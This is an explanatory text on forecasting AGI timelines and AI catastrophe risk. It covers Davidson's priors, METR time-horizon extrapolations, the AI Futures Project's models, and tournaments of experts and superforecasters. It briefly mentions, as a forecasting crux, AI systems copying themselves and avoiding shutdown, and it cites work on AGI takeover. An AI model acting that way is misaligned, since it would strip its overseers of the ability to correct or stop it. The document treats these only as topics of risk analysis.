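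Past conjectures offer a rough check on the effort clock. If total effort had grown by 3% a year, the formula would give a constant chance of about 3% a year. Bergal also found a constant hazard rate, but it was about one-fifth as high. Cotton-Barratt's model can allow for harder problems through a *shape parameter*, α. When total effort rises from z to y, the chance of continued failure is (z/y)^α. The simple formula sets α at 1, which gives a 50% chance of success when total effort doubles. If effort had grown by 3% a year, an α of 0.2 would match Bergal's rate and give a 13% chance of success when total effort doubles. The 3% is only illustrative, but the calculation suggests that 50% is too high. Still, 13% is about twenty times the calendar figure.

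### Davidson's 2021 forecast for AGI

Davidson wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk. He asked what someone should believe about AGI if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and had learned only how much effort went into the field each year and that it had not yet produced AGI. He defined AGI as programs that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

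After 64 years of failure through the end of 2020, the rule of succession gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson replaced the 50% with a lower first-year chance, 1/N. After n years of failure, the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n). The rule of succession is the case where N is 2. With N at 300, the chance for 2021 is 1/364, and the chance by the end of 2036 is 4%.

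He called the result a *semi-informative prior* because it starts from common sense and four reference classes but leaves out evidence about how close AI is to human level.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Davidson's view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tried to build | above 1/3,000; perhaps 1/300 or 1/50 | most informative |
| Other high-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | weakly informative |
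| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least informative |

The best data came from conjectures, the class Davidson thought least like AGI. The most relevant class had only 11 examples, all successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. He considered all these arguments fairly weak, and favoured a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure.

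He then defined trials by inputs to AI research instead of by calendar time. In one version, a trial was a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. In another, it was a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run. Both versions gave higher probabilities because these inputs were growing fast. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, while the overall US research workforce had grown by 4.3%.

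| Trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson combined the three clocks, gave some weight to a start in 2000, and assumed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible. He estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with low and high estimates of 1% and 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

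Several inputs have changed since then. More years have passed without AGI, which lowers the forecast. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central figure for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. But spending on computing power has grown much faster than in his conservative case, which had the largest training run reaching $100 million by 2036. The largest run in 2020, for OpenAI's GPT-3, cost about $4.6 million, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. The researcher-year clock also needs a new unit, since counting human researchers and their papers misses some of the effort once AI systems do part of the research.

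The evidence Davidson deliberately left out has changed as well. He noted that his near-term probabilities were probably too high because the best systems of 2021 were nowhere near AGI, and that reason is much weaker now. According to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power had moved to the 2030s by early 2026. The 8% is therefore a poor guide today. Davidson also concluded that a long record of failure is weak evidence that success is far away, and this has held up better. With a first-year chance of 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/364.

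### How often technology jumps

Some forecasters expect AI to advance in a sudden leap that past progress would not suggest. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for such leaps in the history of other technologies.

The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine that reaches 800 today delivers 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point broke from it.

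Researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty trends had a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had a large one. Only 12 had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events produced all of these jumps. Nuclear weapons, for example, delivered about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. The rating of the best chess program showed no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, a celebrated image-recognition system of 2012, didn't show one either, though the researchers had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with.

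On average, each trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which implies about a 1% chance per decade for any one trend. The researchers had picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so they treat their results as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. But someone who watches 50 independent trends at that rate has a 39% chance of seeing at least one such jump within ten years, so a surprise somewhere in AI is much more likely than one in a particular measure chosen beforehand.

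How often jumps occur also depends on what is measured. Thirteen of 16 trends in a single product feature, such as a ship's size, had a jump of at least ten years, compared with two of six trends in measures closer to a product's main purpose. Nuclear weapons brought no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Similarly, an AI could improve suddenly on one test without a comparable jump in the value of its work.

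Even without a jump, human-level AI could surprise people who were not following the trend.

### When the process has changed

A base rate is useful only while the process that produced it continues. Sometimes a forecaster has better evidence from the start. Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster, points out that a person who sees a car coming can judge whether it will hit them without knowing how often cars hit people. Davidson would not use his method where progress towards a goal is measurable and steady, as it was for the number of transistors on a chip, or where clear warning signs would come long before the event.

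It is harder to notice when a once reliable base rate has stopped working. A single conjecture gives little warning because it stays open until someone solves it. A forecaster can learn more from a large group of similar but easier problems. Suppose that, in a group of 500, about three (0.6%) have been solved each year. If 12 are solved in one year, either something has changed or the forecaster has seen a coincidence that would happen about once in 14,000 years at the old rate.

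Mathematics had a group like this in the problems posed by Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), 111 of them went from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025. In January 2026, two AI enthusiasts used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve one for which nobody could find an earlier proof. In February, AI models solved more than half of ten new research-level questions within a week, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In May, a Google DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each, and an OpenAI model disproved a famous Erdős conjecture from 1946. The rule of succession would have given that conjecture about a 1% chance of being resolved in the coming year. By August, Bloom's list had 565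 solved problems and 652 open ones.

The cost per problem may be the most important of these signs, because calendar years are no longer a good measure of effort when an attempt costs a few hundred dollars and takes little of a mathematician's time.

Some of the 111 changes recorded old proofs that Bloom or others had only just found or checked. At Christmas 2025, the same two enthusiasts announced what they thought was the first Erdős problem solved by AI alone, but within hours another user found that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Erdős problems are also an imperfect guide to the Riemann hypothesis, because they are mostly in areas of mathematics that suit language models and many are far easier. By the summer of 2026, a forecaster had good reason to distrust the 0.6% figure for the Riemann hypothesis but had no comparable record for calculating a better one.

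A forecaster who is unsure whether the old base rate still applies can average the old rate and a new one, weighting each by how likely it is to apply. Suppose the old rate gives a 0.6% chance of a proof in the coming year, and the forecaster sees a 20% chance that the process has changed in a way that raises this to 30%. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 0.6% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 6.5%. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, which is the product of two guesses, so the forecaster should spend time on those guesses rather than on refining the 0.6%.

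It also helps to decide in advance what would count as a change, since each new result is easy to explain away. Sarma and colleagues argue that the assumptions behind forecasts that put AGI far in the future would need revising if AI systems completed several-week software projects on their own or substantially automated more than half of AI research.

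## Estimating timing from trends and models

A base rate takes no account of how close AI already is to the event. A forecaster who can measure progress towards the event can extrapolate the measurements instead:

1. Choose a quantity that people have measured several times and that rises as the event gets closer.
2. Fit its growth. If it grows by a constant factor in each period, one number describes the growth, the doubling time.
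3. Set the level that stands for the event.
4. Extrapolate. The number of doublings still needed is log₂(target level ÷ current level), and multiplying it by the doubling time gives the wait.
5. Widen the result to allow for errors in every earlier step.

### METR's time horizon

AI forecasters often extrapolate the *time horizon*, the length of tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate, measured in human working time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It uses estimates for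 the rest. The professionals start each task with little context, like a new hire, so someone who already knew the code would usually be faster.

An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's successes and failures. The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the task's length for a human, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes in METR's original measurements, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported on the forum LessWrong. Those two numbers make k about 0.8, and the curve then gives GPT-5 a 66% chance on a one-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour one.

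A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Their success rate at that length is about 50% overall, but it varies widely between tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon to 214 minutes. The table uses the revised figures and takes the value for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

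| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because the task set has few long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that the best models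 can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

The estimated doubling time of METR's time horizon depends on the period. In January, METR put it at 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for models released since 2024. It also depends on the tasks. For models released since 2023, the old task set gave 165 days instead of 131. Errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans matter much less. When ErnestScribbler (2026) treated those times as uncertain in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%.

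However, each doubling of the time horizon may not require the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the fast growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may therefore reflect how little the difficulty increased over that range. This can't explain the growth since then, because later models were already past that range.

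### A worked extrapolation

Suppose the best model in April 2026 had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, and a forecaster wants to know when a model will reach eight hours, a full working day. That is a 5.3-fold increase, or about 2.4 doublings. It would take about 10 months (until February 2027) if the horizon doubles every 4 months, and about 17 months (until September 2027) if it doubles every 7 months.

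That range covers only uncertainty about the doubling time. ErnestScribbler also calculated that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That factor equals 1.2 doublings, so the target could be 1.2 to 3.6 doublings away. The wait is therefore between 5 months (1.2 doublings × 4 months) and 25 months (3.6 doublings × 7 months). A forecaster could turn this range into a distribution over dates by giving each input a probability distribution, drawing a few thousand random combinations, and counting how many reach eight hours by each month.

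The reported working week allows a rough check of these trends. The report gives no success rate for it, but suppose it is a 50% horizon of 40 hours. If the 80% horizon is shorter by the same factor as GPT-5's was, about 5.5, then the 80% horizon was already around seven hours in November 2026. It would have been five hours by then with a 4-month doubling time and three hours with a 7-month doubling time. This favours the faster trend, though METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

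Forecasters can make a range too narrow even when they know they should widen it. On 14 January 2026, when the best measured horizon at 50% success was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast what it would be at the end of the year. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 because recent growth looked faster, and put the 20th and 80th percentiles at 15 and 40 hours. By early March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. A horizon of a 40-hour working week in November would be right at the forecast's 80th percentile. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone, 5.3 to 66 hours, was also wider than Cotra's range for the end of the year. A forecast of a measured value has to allow for measurement noise as well as progress.

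### The AI Futures Model

To forecast an event, a forecaster has to decide which horizon it requires, because nothing in particular happens when the horizon passes a given length, such as eight hours. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made the most detailed attempt to do this. Its main milestone is the *Automated Coder*, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

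AI Futures Project published a timelines model with *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. The model gave a date of December 2028 for the "superhuman coder", a milestone slightly stronger than the full automation of coding. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, set his own median at 2030 because the model might contain unknown mistakes, and he now thinks 2030 looks closer to right. In December 2025, the group replaced the model with the *AI Futures Model*, which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous models had. Much of the delay came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

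The new model converts a horizon into a date using *effective compute*, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better software. If a new algorithm reaches the same capability with half the computing power, effective compute has doubled. The forecaster enters the current horizon, its doubling time, the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and whether later doublings will take less additional effective compute than earlier ones. The model uses these inputs to calculate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. It then projects the growth of effective compute from trends in computing power and human research labour, plus the speedup as AI does more of the research. The forecast date is when projected effective compute reaches the required level. Each input is a probability distribution, so repeated simulations produce a distribution of dates.

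In April 2026, the group brought its forecasts forward. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change to METR's revised tasks and to results for new models, which had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon from three years of work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 seemed so impressive.

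A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much each of Kokotajlo's changes matters. It starts from 1.5 hours in April 2026, counts a year of work as 2,000 hours, and assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Reaching three years of work takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old doubling time and 48 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year saves 6 more months, so the new doubling time accounts for about three-quarters of the total reduction.

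These inputs give 42 months, or September 2029, which is more than a year later than Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028. Getting mid-2028 from them requires assuming some acceleration.

### How acceleration moves the date

An Automated Coder might arrive sooner because AI speeds up AI research, or because later doublings are easier. A programmer who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills for a two-year one. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the first n doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. The dates below are central estimates, used in place of the medians a full simulation would give.

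| 80% horizon required | Doublings from 1.5 hours | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month of work | 6.8 | July 2028 | end of 2027 |
| 1 year | 10.4 | September 2029 | July 2028 |
| 3 years | 12.0 | April 2030 | September 2028 |
| 10 years | 13.7 | November 2030 | November 2028 |

For a required horizon of one year, 10% acceleration brings the date forward by about 15 months. With 5% the date is January 2029, and with 20% it is October 2027. Acceleration also makes uncertainty about the required horizon less visible, since the dates span more than two years in the third column but less than one in the last. With 10% acceleration, the formula approaches 40 months as n grows, so the model reaches every horizon, however long, by August 2029, a month before constant growth reaches a horizon of one year.

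It is hard to tell from the measurements which column is right. After a year, constant growth multiplies the horizon by 8, and accelerating growth multiplies it by about 10.5. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 1.3, while the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 times the lower end. METR's January trend included only 11 models that were the best available when they came out. With so few points, it is hard to distinguish continuing acceleration from a single change to a faster but steady rate.

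METR uses a steady exponential. Its researchers found that this fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. There was also early evidence against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, which showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. A commenter on tdo's post pointed out that GPT-5, released that August, had reached only 25 minutes. Growth has been faster since then, which makes acceleration more plausible but doesn't prove it. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post that followed January's revision, instead attributes the faster growth to companies' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once such training takes up a sizeable share of their computing budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months in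 November suggests that the slowdown had not yet begun.

### Which horizon would be enough

The AI Futures Project accepts that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and that perhaps no finite horizon does. Programmers work with colleagues, deal with unclear instructions and produce results that no computer can score, and METR's tasks leave most of this out.

The horizon depends heavily on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks when success is easy to check with few resources, and two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks for a random sample of the work inside AI companies. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, that shorter horizon delays the milestone by only four to six months.

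Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months, and Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay. Naam inferred each model's horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, rather than using METR's own measurements, so some of the gap may come from that conversion. Even so, forecasters of the automation of real work should prefer the companies' figures where they exist, because those figures describe real work.

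METR's November update supports part of Naam's argument. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Extrapolating from tasks with checkable answers may therefore give a fair date for automating routine programming but a much too early date for automating the choice of what to research.

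### Coding speed-up and revenue

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project responded to the weaknesses of the horizon with two other ways to locate the milestone. For one of them, the group fits a curve relating the leading AI developer's annual revenue to its models' ECI scores, then guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company uses to serve customers.

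The group prefers the other, *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes the software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the extrapolation uses uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. With these inputs, uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

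| Inputs | Wait from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 32 required, not 20 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, not 5 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.2, not 2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 4, not 2 | 13 months | September 2027 |

The required level matters much less for uplift than for the horizon, which is the group's main reason for preferring uplift. The largest doubt is now about the current level of uplift. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. Moving from 1.2 to 4 changes the forecast date by 20 months. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a judgement between the result of a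 study with a known bias and employees' opinions of their own productivity.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that speeding up human coders is no evidence that AI can work without them, since multiplying zero autonomous output by a large number still gives zero. The reply was that AI will take over coding gradually until it can do everything, so the speedup, or uplift, is a fair guide to how much is left to automate. The objection has some merit for the final stage of automation. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 5% at their old speed, the uplift would be 20, but the company would still need its engineers for that 5%.

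The methods based on horizon, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and all three assume that recent growth will continue. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that these people may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing the inputs. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the model's forecast was overconfident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

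### The November 2026 revision

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect a *Superhuman AI Researcher* to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates, had given this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also sees a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

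Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives its main figures. A combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of this acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, which is the figure they use.

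Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues therefore kept only the simulations that matched it, and in those the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This step assumes that METR's estimate is correct and that the model is otherwise reliable. The second assumption is a strong one, since the model had given the speed-up such a low probability. The group looked for the model's mistakes without reaching a firm conclusion, and also tried simpler extrapolations. Extending the recent rate of progress gives July or September 2027, the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and employees' reports of their own speed-up give mid-2028. These estimates, including the model's, span well over a year, which is a wide range for an event that may be only a year away.

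The estimated 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI is uncertain. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmarks, METR's estimates of the increase in pace ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold. If AI's share of the increase is held at 80%, the speed-up due to AI ranges from about 1.1 to 2.5. If the increase is 1.9-fold but AI's share is 40%, the speed-up is only 1.4. Outsiders can't check the share because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The revision is good reason to take 2027 seriously, but a forecaster should keep substantial probability on later years.

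The group's dates also assume that development goes as fast as the technology allows. Like LEAP's 2050, they are conditional, so the overall median is later. If a conditional forecast gives a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, a 25% chance of a slowdown that rules this out would lower the overall chance to 45%.

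## Estimating the probability of a catastrophe

When human-level AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe are separate questions. Forecasters have no past AI catastrophes to count and no measured trend that leads up to one. So they have asked people for their opinions, used the frequencies of other kinds of events, or split a catastrophe into steps and multiplied the probabilities of the steps.

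### Asking experts and superforecasters

The largest attempt to ask people directly how likely a catastrophe is was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, 89 superforecasters took part, along with 80 experts in fields including AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. A *catastrophe* meant the death of more than 10% of all people within five years, or about 800 million at today's population. *Extinction* meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

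The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had four stages. Participants forecast alone, then compared reasons in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then worked in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers wanted to reward both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

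| Median chance that AI causes extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| By 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| By 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate for 2100 is eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for 2030 is 200 times as high. Superforecasters placed more than 90% of the century's risk after 2050, while the AI experts placed slightly under two-thirds of it there. One likely reason is that superforecasters in 2022 gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2050. The superforecasters on the LEAP panel now expect it sooner. Anyone who agrees with the tournament forecasters about how dangerous AGI would be, but expects it sooner than they did, should raise the 0.03% estimate.

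Estimates also depend on how severe the event is. The superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%, more than five times their figure for extinction from AI. For all causes, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction among experts, and 9% and 1% among superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement about AI may come from differences in how dangerous people think the world is in general.

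The forecasts behind these medians varied enormously within each group. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest superforecaster estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Apart from two outliers, the 29 AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, so few of them were close to the 3% median.

The medians also depend on who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A commenter under the announcement suggested that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world may be unusually open to the idea. However, the survey of AI researchers that AI Impacts ran in the same year did not recruit people for an interest in catastrophe, and its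 median estimate was a 5% chance of a long-run outcome as bad as human extinction, though only about one in six of the invited researchers responded.

Four months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but is less so if people look for support for what they already think, especially when nobody will soon prove them wrong. Participants gave more practical explanations. One said that feedback on a forecast often came more than a week later, after they had forgotten their reasoning. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects.

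Both groups later proved about equally accurate on the tournament's short-run questions, so their records give little reason to prefer either answer for 2100.

### What divides sceptics from the concerned

To find out why people disagreed, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were experts. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse of the population or economy that lasted at least a million years.

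The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of that fall was due to the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the reasons for the gap between the groups are more informative than its size, which does not reflect opinion in general.

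Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of their disagreement. Both groups also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But they differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, with a median forecast of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

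The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would lead to one of a broad set of very bad outcomes, including a halving of the population, within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement about the risk by 2100 was therefore about speed. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted that an advanced AI could easily kill everyone. The concerned group started from the extinctions that often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

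The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. To test a crux, they make *conditional forecasts*, estimates of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. In an example from the institute, a concerned participant gives a 25% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance of a particular event by 2030. The participant would lower the estimate of catastrophe to 6.2% if the event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it did not. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the two conditional forecasts must average to the original estimate: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

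One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were not strong cruxes. Events before 2030 will probably not settle the dispute, unless they are ones the participants failed to think of.

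### Percentages against odds

The tournament's organisers also surveyed the public. When they asked for a percentage, the median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. When they asked for odds in the form "1 in so many" and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was less than 1 in 10 million. The second method lowered the median by a factor of about a million.

Most respondents probably had only a vague opinion, such as "possible but unlikely", and used the scale they were given to turn it into a number, so their answers could differ between percentages and odds even though 5% and 1 in 20 are the same probability. A percentage scale suggests an answer between 1 and 99, whereas people mostly associate long odds with lotteries and lightning. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement wrote that a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low while 1 in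 1,000 sounds high.

The organisers changed both the format and the examples, so nobody can tell which had more effect. Another commenter proposed a follow-up in which people asked for percentages would see rare events, such as death by lightning, and people asked for odds would see more common ones, such as rolling a five. If the examples matter more than the format, the percentages should then be lower.

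Neither answer seems to reflect a real belief, but the lower one is harder to defend. Experts put the chance of a very large asteroid impact at about one in a billion per year, according to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), or about 1 in 13 million between 2022 and 2100. Someone who thought extinction from all causes combined was that unlikely would have to assign almost no probability to extinction from nuclear war, pandemics or AI. This does not make 5% right, because the true probability could lie well between the two.

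A forecaster can get closer to what someone believes by asking for comparisons. The first question might be whether extinction by 2100 is more likely than a coin landing heads ten times in a row (about 1 in 1,000). If the person says yes, the forecaster can ask about five heads in a row (1 in 32), and if they say no, about twenty (about 1 in a million). A few such questions can narrow the range without anyone having to choose between percentages and odds, though the events used for comparison may also influence the answers.

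It is unclear how far this problem extends to experts. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts, because most already had views on the subject, and among superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. A commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be huge. A shift of three orders of magnitude, half as many as in the public survey, would lower the AI experts' estimate from 3% to 0.003%.

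### Reference classes for extinction

Both sides in the 2023 study relied on a reference class. The sceptics were thinking of the ordinary pace of history, and the concerned of what humans did to other animals. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected several such classes and calculated the probability of extinction within fifty years that each would imply.

| What is counted | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
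|---|---|---|---|
| Species that die out after a more capable one appears | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Human extinction from a threatening invention | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI incidents so far, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% |

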